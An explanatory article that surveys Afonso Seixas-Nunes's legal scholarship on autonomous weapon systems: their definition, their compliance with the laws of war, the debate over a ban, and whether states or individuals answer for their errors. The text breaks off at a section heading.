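# Afonso Seixas-Nunes on the legality and accountability of autonomous weapon systems

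## Who is Afonso Seixas-Nunes, and what does he mean by an autonomous weapon?

Afonso Seixas-Nunes is a Portuguese Jesuit priest and professor of international law. He writes about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which find and attack targets without a person directing each strike, and about who should be held accountable when they cause unlawful harm. His main work is *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Cambridge University Press published in May 2022. He treats AWS as weapons rather than a new kind of combatant. When a system's own software errors cause the harm, he attributes that harm to the state that deployed the system. He also wants designers and programmers to be criminally liable if they knowingly accept the risk of a war crime.

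Seixas-Nunes was born in Porto in 1973, took a law degree at the Portuguese Catholic University there and joined the Jesuits in 1998, according to Boston College Law School. He studied philosophy and theology and became a priest in 2010. He then took a master's degree at the London School of Economics, with a dissertation on drones, as Meyerhoff (2026) recounts in *Law Professor Fr. Afonso Seixas-Nunes, SJ, Contemplates AI, War and Human Dignity*. His doctorate at the University of Essex, which he completed in early 2019, was on autonomous weapons. By then he held a research fellowship at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. He taught at Saint Louis University from August 2021 and was still there when Meyerhoff profiled him in April 2026. He is now a tenured associate professor at Boston College, where he was due to start teaching in September 2026, as BC Law Magazine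 reports in *Faculty Expands*.

In an interview for Saint Louis University's *Afonso Seixas-Nunes, S.J* (2023), he traced his interest in the field to a rule that obliges the parties to a conflict to tell families how their relatives died. He said that armies know the names of their dead soldiers but not always those of dead civilians, who "become faceless".

### The law and the book

Seixas-Nunes works in international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects people who take no part in it. He told the interviewer that writers who prefer the name "law of armed conflict" tend to stress what states may do on the battlefield, while those who prefer "international humanitarian law" stress the protection of civilians. Most of the rules he applies are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva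 Conventions of 1949. They include the duties to review new weapons and to take precautions before an attack. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try. The court has jurisdiction only over human beings, so it cannot try a state or a machine. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

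The book grew out of Seixas-Nunes's Essex doctorate, and he still calls it a "thesis" in the introduction. Chapter 1 covers the technology. Chapter 2 compares the definitions proposed by Ireland, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and reviews the legal, ethical and political arguments for a ban. Chapter 3 examines what "autonomy" can mean for a weapon, and chapter 4 assesses AWS under the rules on weapons and targeting. Chapter 5, on accountability, is the longest, at more than seventy pages. In it, he bases his whole account of responsibility on the distinction between malfunctions, accidents and errors.

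### A weapon with a mission

Seixas-Nunes gives his fullest definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States* (2022), an article in the Portuguese defence journal *Nação e Defesa*. He defines it as a weapon system that people design and program for a mission, that can adapt, and that identifies, selects and engages military targets without human intervention.

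The term "weapon system" excludes the idea of a new agent on the battlefield. Several scholars have suggested that such machines blur the line between combatants and their weapons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, for example, proposed in 2022 to define an AWS as an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Seixas-Nunes answers them in "Scapegoats!", his chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen. He grants that the term "artificial agent" need not equate machines with people. But agency in law entails liability, and he holds that no machine, however adaptive, is a moral agent. In chapter 3 of his own book, he also rejects a more technical argument for treating an AWS as an agent. This argument, from delegation, relies on the Latin maxim *qui facit per alium, facit per se* (whoever acts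 through another acts himself), and would make an AWS a legal agent to which a commander had delegated a task.

Seixas-Nunes's definition requires human programming in order to exclude science fiction. He writes that military personnel will establish the variables, the weights and the structure of the algorithm, which leaves no room for "self-determination" by the machine. This is partly wrong as a description of machine learning. Engineers choose a neural network's structure, training data and training goal, but the training process sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. The error matters because his later argument that these systems are opaque depends on nobody having written the weights by hand.

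"For a mission" means that the weapon is sent on a specific, well-defined operation. Seixas-Nunes complains that lawyers often forget this, although roboticists repeat it often. "Adaptive" means that after a person switches the system on, it gathers new information from the battlefield and uses it to find a target and choose when and how to strike. In the 2024 chapter he adds "assertiveness", a term he takes from Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini for a feedback mechanism that keeps the system on its objective as its surroundings change.

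Seixas-Nunes does not always end his definition with "without human intervention"; in *What happened to the Lubanga Case?* (2022), a post on his publisher's blog, he writes "without human supervision" instead. An officer who watches a weapon and could stop it, but does not, supervises without intervening, so the two wordings cover different weapons. Seixas-Nunes finds similar inconsistency in government documents, where the Americans wrote of operating without human intervention and the British of operating without human control, and he blames it for much of the confusion in the debate.

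### The American and British definitions

Most scholars use the definition in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The definition covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Seixas-Nunes objects that this does not distinguish AWS from machines that armed forces have owned for decades. His examples are Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. He argues that both follow rigid rules and that people have programmed their targets in advance.

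Phalanx is an awkward example for Seixas-Nunes, though. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper, that it has carried out search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking and firing without operator input since 1980. Whether that counts as identifying a target depends partly on how "identifying" is defined, but Phalanx plainly lacks the adaptability that Seixas-Nunes requires.

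British doctrine made the opposite mistake and set the threshold too high. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence wrote of AWS as "self-aware", and in 2017 it required that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Seixas-Nunes reads this language as tacitly attributing a mind to the weapon. His own threshold is higher than the American one, because the weapon must adapt, but much lower than the British one, because it need not understand anything.

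Governments have not adopted his requirement that an autonomous weapon be able to adapt. The text that the chair of the CCW expert group circulated in June 2026 describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition. Neither definition requires the weapon to adapt. A machine that finds and attacks targets by a fixed rule would therefore meet the diplomats' definition but not his.

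### Functional autonomy

Seixas-Nunes sees a general problem behind these disputes over wording, which he calls the "misappropriation of language". Philosophers and lawyers use "autonomy" for people's capacity to govern themselves, while engineers use it for a system that carries out a task without someone giving it instructions. When the engineers' term is used in a legal argument, people tend to read the philosophers' meaning into it. One of his examples is the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, who wrote that operators must ensure that an autonomous system "can exercise constant care". Constant care for civilians is a duty under Additional Protocol I, and Seixas-Nunes replies that a state's obligation to make sure its weapons comply with the law is different from giving the weapon the duty of care. He proposes the term "functional autonomy" for the engineers' sense, in which an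 artificial system performs tasks without human supervision, with no implication about its status.

Schraagen (2024) makes a comparable argument that machines have only "bounded autonomy", just as human beings have only bounded rationality, and that these bounds make meaningful human control over military systems possible. Seixas-Nunes is more pessimistic. In the blog post, he finds it "highly questionable" that an operator could exercise any control once the system is running.

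Seixas-Nunes uses a three-part model to describe how the weapon gets from activation to attack. He calls the whole program "the algorithm for the mission" and divides it along the steps of an ordinary military operation. If a commander sent an AWS against tanks in a particular valley, the algorithm for situation assessment would gather and evaluate sensor data about what is in the valley. The selection algorithm would pick a target from the candidates, and the algorithm for situation management would carry out the attack.

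He sets this inside a cycle adapted from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. The loop has become one of the most cited ideas in military thought, as HCSS notes in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025). Seixas-Nunes replaces "decide" with "select", making it OOSA. This fits his view that algorithms optimise rather than decide. He told Meyerhoff in 2026 that the computer works out which outcome has the highest probability and selects it. He does not always keep to this wording, and in the 2024 chapter he calls the selection step "decision".

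### Two dissociations

Seixas-Nunes places AWS at the end of a long development in which soldiers have moved farther from their weapons, and he distinguishes two kinds of distance. The familiar kind is "dissociation of risk". A drone pilot sits far from the fighting, and an army that sends machines on dull, dirty and dangerous missions protects its own people from physical and psychological harm. He considers this a real advantage.

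The pilot of a remote-controlled drone sends commands and monitors what it sends back, but with an AWS that exchange stops at activation, a drawback termed "dissociation of communication". Seixas-Nunes writes that operators have never before trusted weapons enough to stay out of their decision-making. He concludes that the less the operator can do during the attack, the more the law should require of the people who built and programmed the system beforehand.

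### Opaque and unpredictable

In his account, that silence is dangerous because of the kind of software involved. Older weapons run on deterministic algorithms, fixed instructions that turn a given input into a given action through steps an engineer can read. Seixas-Nunes expects AWS to use neural networks, layers of simple computing units loosely modelled on the brain. A network learns from examples or by trial and error, and it learns predictive patterns, not causes. It can learn to recognise a tank very reliably without containing a rule that defines one.

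In the *Nação e Defesa* article, he concludes from this that nobody can predict how the layers will process an unfamiliar input, and that nobody may be able to reconstruct afterwards why the network produced its result. Observers see the inputs and outputs but not the relations the network has drawn in between, hence the term "black box". He also quotes research by Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, who call instability the "Achilles' heel" of modern AI. Schraagen, introducing the 2024 volume, explains that instability can mean that small changes to an image are enough to fool a network that classifies it.

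All of this supports caution, but not the blog post's claim that neural networks are "unpredictable by definition". Opacity and unpredictability are separate properties. A trained network with fixed weights will normally return the same answer to the same input, even if nobody understands why. Its behaviour is hard to predict on the battlefield because inputs keep arising there that the testers never tried. That is a serious problem, but it is one of degree, and more testing reduces it.

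It therefore matters a good deal whether the weights stay fixed. Seixas-Nunes writes that an AWS can "learn" while it carries out its mission, and in the 2024 chapter he describes systems that determine independently who or what is a military target and "create their own set of values". He could mean that the network changes its own weights in the field, or only that an already trained network responds to new sensor data. He described it the second way to Meyerhoff in 2026, saying that the network combines data from its surroundings with the original instruction.

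Only the weaker reading fits what is known of current weapons. Sari writes that the widespread working assumption is that AWS do not define their own target sets. Operators specify a target profile in advance, and the system searches for objects that match it. Sari expects AWS to perform only such late steps in the targeting process for the foreseeable future, partly because a weapon carries far less computing power than a headquarters. This alone does not settle the question, because a recogniser could keep updating itself even with a fixed profile. But armies have a strong reason to avoid such updating. The US directive requires tests to show that a system will function as anticipated, and a weapon that altered its own weights after launch would no longer be the weapon that passed them. If the weights are fixed, any error the network makes over the target was already latent in it when it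 left the factory, where people might have found it. This gives some reason to doubt Seixas-Nunes's category of errors that involve no human fault.

### Do such weapons exist?

In 2022 Seixas-Nunes gave conflicting answers about whether autonomous weapons already exist. In the April article he writes that autonomous weapons, "long considered a mere possibility, are now a reality", and names Turkish Kargu drones in Syria, an Israeli drone swarm in Gaza and Russian KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine. In the July blog post he writes that they do "not yet exist", which he says makes any analysis difficult. He also places them in the "not too distant future" in the book.

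The July answer fits his own definition better. The weapons he listed in April may well meet the American test, but he offers no evidence that any of them adapted to its surroundings as he requires. Since then the American test has become easy to meet. A swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut about two years ago, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), a summary of an article by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. Once the swarm is launched, he said, "we know everything will be dead" inside the chosen zone. The drones chose whom to hit within an area people had picked, and nothing in that description requires a network that goes on learning after launch.

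## Can these weapons obey the laws of war, and should they be banned?

Seixas-Nunes tests AWS against three rules of Additional Protocol I: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Diplomats wrote these rules in the 1970s for commanders and soldiers. Applying them to an AWS means working out what the machine would have to detect or calculate, and what people would still have to do.

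### What the rules would demand of a machine

The rule of distinction in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Some targets are easy for a machine to identify. A munition that homes in on military radar has to recognise a signal that civilians seldom emit. People are much harder to classify. A soldier who has surrendered still wears his uniform, and a farmer with a rifle may be guarding his livestock. The machine would have to infer conduct and intention from sensor data, and hold its fire when a person's status is in doubt, because Article 50 presumes that such a person is a civilian.

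A policy paper from the German research institute GIGA (2026) ranks three settings by difficulty: demilitarised zones, where there should be few civilians; the front line, where everything moves fast; and cities, where fighters live among civilians. It concludes that AWS in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians in cities. Its own examples give that claim little support. It classes the Switchblade and Shahed-136 drones as having a human in the loop. The two systems it classes as operating without one are Harpy, which attacks radars, and the American Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which detects the heat of vehicles. Neither is designed to tell fighters from civilians. The doubt about cities is reasonable, but it rests more on the difficulty of the task than on a record of failures.

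Proportionality, also in Article 51, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A machine could help estimate the harm. The US military already has a formal method for estimating collateral damage before a strike, which Seixas-Nunes discusses in his book. The military advantage is harder to estimate, because it depends on a wider plan that may have changed since launch. Comparing the two is harder still, because the Protocol gives no rule for weighing military advantage against civilian harm. A programmer could limit civilian deaths to a set number for one mission, but then a person has made the judgement in advance, for circumstances they can only guess at.

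Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give a warning where circumstances allow. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that no longer communicates with anyone. Either the weapon must detect the change itself, or its operators must confine it to an area small enough and a time short enough that little can change. Seixas-Nunes distinguishes *ex ante* from *ex post* precautions and discusses self-destruct mechanisms under the latter.

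### Who has to prove it?

Seixas-Nunes holds that these rules bind states whatever technology they use. He cites the Australia-based lawyer Rain Liivoja, who calls IHL "technology neutral", and the International Court of Justice, which wrote in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian principles apply to past and future weapons. In *AWS and the IHL Requirements* (2022), the fourth chapter of his book, he argues that because the rules are long established, roboticists have to prove that their systems will reliably comply. Other writers ask instead whether AWS are a challenge for IHL.

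Seixas-Nunes does not treat AWS as unlawful in themselves. He asks whether a weapon is lawful as such, which is a matter for legal review before use, and separately whether a particular use of it is lawful. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also treat the prohibition on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature separately. A system that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may therefore still be lawful against warships on an empty stretch of sea.

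His allocation of the burden of proof seems to conflict with another principle he cites. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. On that view, anyone who claims that the law forbids a weapon must prove it. The two principles are compatible because a state that is free to own a weapon must still verify its targets when it attacks. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, a 2024 article in a German journal of military ethics, also divides the burden by issue and concludes that supporters of a ban have not yet met theirs. Seixas-Nunes's demand for proof therefore works well as a condition for deploying a given system, but it does not show that the law should prohibit the whole class until someone supplies the proof.

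### Jensen and "constant care"

The dispute with Eric Talbot Jensen over the term "constant care" is also about who can perform the duties in Article 57. Jensen denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting at all, as he indicates in the title of another article, "The (Erroneous) Requirement of Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict".

The treaty's wording partly supports both Jensen and Seixas Nunes. Its first sentence on precautions requires that "constant care shall be taken", without specifying who must take it. The more detailed duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to mean people. Jensen reads that phrase to cover every level of command, including anyone who orders an autonomous system into battle. Seixas Nunes at first calls this debatable, pointing to the drafting history and the separate rules on commanders' responsibility.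 He later writes that Jensen is "correct to extend" the article's obligations, and applies them to everyone who designs and programs an AWS for a specific mission. He also cites the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the persons who authorise, direct or operate such systems to use appropriate care. Both lawyers would therefore apply the duty to more people, and they disagree only about whether it also applies to the machine.

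Seixas-Nunes has the stronger argument about language, since a duty means little if its holder cannot answer for breaking it. But the requirement that care be "constant" is a problem for him that Jensen avoids. If only people can take care, and they lose contact with the weapon when they activate it, then nobody is taking care in the ordinary sense for the rest of the mission. His best answer is that people take the care beforehand, through testing, tight limits on the mission and a mechanism for ending it. This is plausible for a ten-minute attack on an armoured column, but much less so for a weapon that searches for targets over a town for a day.

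### Precise labels and vague laws

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Seixas-Nunes quotes at length, raises a technical objection. Engineers commonly train a recognition system on examples that people have labelled, such as thousands of images marked "tank" or "not tank". Even a model that gives its answer as a probability needs definite answers to learn from during training. Venkatasubramanian asks how a system could learn which targets satisfy distinction, proportionality and precaution when it depends on precise labelling "that almost cannot exist by design". Lawyers have deliberately kept terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" open so that people can apply them to unforeseen cases.

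Seixas-Nunes responds by looking at rules of engagement, a military command's orders on when and within what limits its forces may use force. A commander can replace the open term "military objective" with, say, three types of armoured vehicle in one valley, and engineers can label those. Whoever draws up the list still has to decide what the vague term covers. Seixas-Nunes sees a danger that badly designed rules would build a violation into the weapon. He compares this to Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, whose faults led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters, and to Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it.

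A worse possibility is that the engineers find a label that is precise but wrong. Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) gives the example of targeting software that can mark a person as a combatant partly because they often change phone numbers. A machine can learn that rule easily, but people can change phones often without taking part in hostilities. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military AI is mechanising and objectivising targeting law itself. If so, the law's open terms could gradually come to mean whatever the systems can measure.

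Venkatasubramanian's objection is strongest for proportionality, where experienced officers shown the same facts might disagree about the right label. It is much weaker for a system that attacks only ships or radars.

### Would machines do better than soldiers?

The case for AWS starts from the mistakes people make in targeting. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023 that cognitive biases, fear, anger and the pressure of the moment impair human targeting decisions. People anchor on first impressions and trust sources too readily. Machines do not panic or seek revenge, and Heller expects AWS to misidentify fewer targets as recognition technology improves.

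Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replied to him in the same journal. She thinks it is a mistake to frame the question as human versus machine, because armed forces are mostly combining the two. Her main examples are Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which propose targets for people to approve. One source told the Israeli magazine *+972* that officers spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, mainly to check that the target was male. Human assumptions go into the data and labels, and the system's output then influences what people decide, so it is hard to say whose error led to a mistaken strike.

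Bo also asks what "accurate" would mean. A system must recognise both the things it may attack and the people it may not, and states admit that it is still difficult to train a machine to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. Accuracy rates are measured on test data, which may look nothing like a new battlefield. There is no agreed error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. Heller needs to compare machines with soldiers, but there are no good statistics on how often soldiers make mistakes.

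This is a strong reply to any confident claim that machines are already better than soldiers, but without the statistics we can't confidently claim that they are worse either. Lavender is also not an AWS, since a person approved each target. If the *+972* account is right, it is evidence against hasty human approval at least as much as against machines. Heller's argument still holds in a conditional form, which is that if a particular system has been shown to make fewer errors than soldiers in the same setting, its errors are a poor reason to forbid it.

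Seixas-Nunes is closer to Heller's position than his caution about neural networks suggests. In *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the fifth chapter of his book, he writes that what matters legally is who or what guarantees better compliance with IHL. He told Meyerhoff that AI allows "very precise strikes" on one person walking down a street, so an army can avoid bombing a building or a whole district. But this precision is about where the missile lands, and it doesn't protect someone the software has misidentified.

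Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to AWS even assuming the weapons follow the rules better than people do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy conscript or let him live. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this human capacity to do more than the law requires central to how law regulates war, and a machine that applied the rules perfectly would lack it.

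Commanders could program some restraint, for instance by ordering a system never to attack sleeping troops. That would protect a class of people chosen in advance, whereas a soldier can decide to spare a particular person in the moment. A harder problem is that soldiers with the discretion to show more mercy than the law requires can also use it to break the law, and Heller's evidence about anger and fear concerns such violations. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument therefore depends partly on how often soldiers show restraint, and on how much weight a spared life should have against a wrongful killing that a machine would have avoided.

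### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners have tried to settle these matters by demanding "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase the British organisation Article 36 has promoted since 2013. It usually means that people must understand enough about a weapon and its target, and keep enough power over the attack, to make a real judgement and answer for it. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, attributes the phrase's success with governments partly to "constructive ambiguity". States that disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins can still discuss how much control people should have.

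The ambiguity matters when somebody has to apply the phrase. A supervisor with two seconds to stop any of twenty drones would have a veto, but GIGA warns that control of this kind may be illusory at the speed of autonomous operations. The 20-second approvals Bo describes suggest that even a required sign-off can become a formality. A workable standard would have to specify the time available, the information on the screen and the size of the area under attack.

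Seixas-Nunes's position on control is unclear. By his definition, an AWS acts without human intervention. Yet he calls the eleven guiding principles that the CCW expert group agreed in 2019 a "note of optimism", and infers from them that people will stay "in or on the loop" throughout the "decision-making process". A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs approval for each attack, and "on the loop" if he or she supervises the weapon and can stop it. If people were always in one of those positions, few weapons would fit his definition.

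The principles do not support the conclusion he draws from them. He quotes three: IHL applies fully to these weapons; humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, across the weapon's life cycle; and risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. A state could satisfy all three with a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, as long as people remained answerable for it. Another of the eleven principles allows human-machine interaction to take various forms and occur at various stages.

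On a charitable reading, his "decision-making process" covers everything from design to deployment. That would resolve the contradiction by making designers and programmers part of the process, which also fits his later argument about their duties. But "on the loop" refers to supervision during an attack, and on this looser reading the principles would not require anyone to supervise the weapon when it selects civilians as targets. The principles are also not legally binding, so he seems too optimistic about them on either reading.

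### Should states ban them?

The campaign for a ban took shape in 2012 and 2013. Anderson and Waxman, in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), say it was modelled on the 1990s campaign against landmines, with Human Rights Watch at the centre of the coalition. In 2013 the UN expert Christof Heyns asked all states to declare national moratoria. By 2022, by Seixas Nunes's count, 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations wanted a pre-emptive ban. States developing the technology or opposed to regulating it in advance included the United States, Russia, Israel, India, Britain, France and Germany.

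He told Meyerhoff in April 2026 that the use of AWS is inevitable and a ban is unrealistic, because countries that want the technology will disregard the law. A good deal supports this view. The states whose consent to a ban matters most have been the least willing to give it, and inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count warheads. GIGA points out that the software behind an autonomous weapon comes largely from civilian technology and crosses borders instantly, and that Iran built its drone programme with commercial parts despite decades of sanctions.

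Supporters of a ban often cite blinding laser weapons as a precedent, since states prohibited them in 1995 before any army had used them widely. The Strategist's *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems* replies that early evidence allowed reliable predictions of the injuries lasers would cause, whereas the harm from AWS is still largely hypothetical.

In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, challenges both the argument that these weapons are inevitable and the claim that machines would follow the rules more closely than people. The best argument for her side is that a treaty can work even if some states ignore it. It can make a weapon harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, and it gives courts and allies a clear rule to apply when someone breaks it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997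 treaty against landmines, yet the legal trade in mines almost ended. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave that treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that such bans hold less well among states that expect to be attacked. If powerful states will disregard a ban because they want the weapon, as Seixas-Nunes argues, they may equally disregard the rules on responsibility that he proposes instead.

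Supporters of regulation have largely moved towards something narrower than a ban on all autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) called for a treaty that requires meaningful human control and prohibits weapons that operate without it. Cottier (2023), a Swiss member of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, proposed a similar middle course, starting with universal recognition that weapons which select and kill without such control can never comply with the law. GIGA wants a binding prohibition on unpredictable systems. It is most worried by those that keep learning in the field, because nobody can test behaviour that a weapon has not yet acquired. Such a ban would take away little that armies now rely on, but it would cover the more ambitious machine that Seixas-Nunes sometimes describes, which "learns" during its mission.

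UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that kill without human control "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to CUAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons*. Seixas-Nunes wrote in April 2022 that eight years of CCW talks had brought little consensus. The UN General Assembly has since passed a resolution making these weapons a separate item on its agenda. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 article that argues for a treaty, welcomes the resolution. GIGA attributes the lack of agreed limits partly to politics, since the major powers, above all the United States and China, have shown little interest in binding controls on military AI. Their reluctance is consistent with Seixas-Nunes's prediction, but states that planned to ignore the law would have little reason to avoid being bound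 by it.

### The Church and the Jesuit

Seixas-Nunes lists the Holy See among the states that want a ban. Pope Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to artificial intelligence. Meyerhoff quotes him as writing that autonomous weapon systems "can never be morally responsible subjects" and calling for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". According to Meyerhoff, Pope Leo XIV has gone further by calling for total disarmament, and has warned against letting algorithms make choices in "fundamental areas of human dignity".

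Meyerhoff's article presents the popes' views alongside an interview in which Seixas-Nunes speaks mostly as a lawyer and teacher. He regards it as "one of my missions as a Jesuit" to explain AI, including its dangers and advantages, to a public he thinks is badly informed. He also told Meyerhoff that an algorithm cannot be ethical, because ethics requires human understanding. This is close to what Francis wrote about moral responsibility, but the argument does not depend on a religious premise.

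He has also written for Catholic readers, publishing "Uma guerra pouco humana? Os chamados Sistemas Autónomos de Guerra" ("A not very humane war? The so-called autonomous systems of war") in *Brotéria*, the journal of the Portuguese Jesuits, in 2017. Saint Louis University's *Select CICL Faculty Scholarship* (2025) lists this article alongside a paper he gave in Lisbon in December 2023 on proportionality, new technologies and just war theory. Augustine and Aquinas shaped that theory, which concerns when and how people may fight. His doubts about a ban rest on a forecast of what states will do, so they do not put him at odds with the Holy See on the morality of these weapons.

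## When does the state answer for what the weapon does?

Even the most carefully tested autonomous weapon will sometimes hit people whom the law protects. For Seixas-Nunes, who should answer for the harm depends on what caused it.

### Malfunction, accident and error

Suppose an army sends an AWS to destroy rocket launchers in a valley, and the weapon hits a civilian bus. In the introduction to his book, Seixas-Nunes distinguishes three possible causes.

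A malfunction is a technical or hardware failure. For example, the weapon correctly identifies a rocket launcher, but a steering fin jams and the missile veers into the bus. Any guided missile can fail in this way, so he does not regard malfunctions as a new legal problem. Nobody was at fault, and he holds no individual responsible.

Seixas-Nunes uses "accident" for a case that results from human fault in designing, programming, maintaining or using the system. For example, the bus may have been standing outside a hospital, and a programmer may have left out the list of protected sites that would have kept the weapon away. The term is confusing, since in ordinary English "accident" often means that nobody was to blame. In his scheme, individuals should answer personally only for accidents.

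An error comes from the system's own processing of data. For example, every part may work, the programmer may have loaded the list, and the developers may have carefully tested the network, but the system still classifies a bus with luggage strapped to its roof as a rocket launcher. Seixas-Nunes considers this the truly new problem and writes that the chain of causation has "no link whatsoever with human behaviour".

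### The alleged responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, applied the idea to weapons and described the obstacles to holding any person accountable under criminal or civil law.

Seixas-Nunes denies that there is such a gap, even for errors. He starts from the point that nobody proposes to put the machine itself on trial. The International Criminal Court can convict a person only if they acted with intent and knowledge, and when the weapon errs, nobody intended or expected the bus to be hit. In his blog post, he adds that the network handles data its programmer and commander have never seen, in quantities they could not control. But the law of war still applies to the weapon and binds the state that deployed it.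 The state can be responsible without a guilty mind, so somebody is always legally accountable. He had already reached this view in his doctoral thesis, *The Legitimacy and Accountability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), where he wrote that for errors states "shall accept their full responsibility".

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof agrees with him about individual criminal liability. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody can or should be criminally liable.

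His conclusion is also less contentious than it sounds. As Pacholska (2022) points out in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Human Rights Watch had accepted that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily to the user state". It objected to the lack of personal accountability, and Seixas-Nunes concedes that this is lacking for errors. He and the campaigners therefore disagree mainly about whether a state's responsibility is enough. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat state and personal responsibility as complementary, which suggests that one cannot simply replace the other.

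### Attribution, breach and reparation

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Most lawyers accept its articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so whatever soldiers do in that capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders.

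State responsibility does not require a guilty mind. Its purpose is to restore a lawful situation between states, so a tribunal asks whose conduct it was and whether that conduct met the state's obligation. The soldiers' state of mind matters only if the rule they broke refers to it.

A state responsible for a violation must stop it, offer guarantees against repetition where circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. For the bus, reparation would probably mean compensation and a formal apology. The guarantees could matter more for software than for soldiers, because every copy of the network would have the same flaw and the army might have to withdraw or retrain all of them.

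Seixas-Nunes describes errors as having no link "whatsoever" with human behaviour. Pacholska notes that, on a plain reading of current law, only human conduct can be attributed to a state. An error with no such link would therefore leave nothing to attribute. Her answer is that the relevant conduct is the commander's decision to use the weapon. That would save his conclusion, provided he dropped the claim that errors have no link at all with human behaviour.

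Pacholska sees a drawback in relying on the commander, who might face disciplinary or criminal charges over a complex weapon that had passed its review and tests. For hypothetical future weapons that change their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, solely for attribution. She stresses that this would give the machine no moral agency or legal personality. Even so, Seixas-Nunes could hardly accept her suggestion without weakening his case against calling weapons agents.

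Scholars also disagree about malfunctions. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an excuse for events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to comply with the law. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, takes the stricter view that a state is always responsible under IHL for its own weapons' malfunctions. If Pacholska is right, a government would have a strong motive to present a network's mistake as a mechanical failure. Seixas-Nunes insists that errors are not malfunctions, which would block that defence. A state also cannot use the excuse if it has assumed the risk of the event, as it arguably does by deploying a weapon it knows to be unpredictable.

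### Two duties before launch

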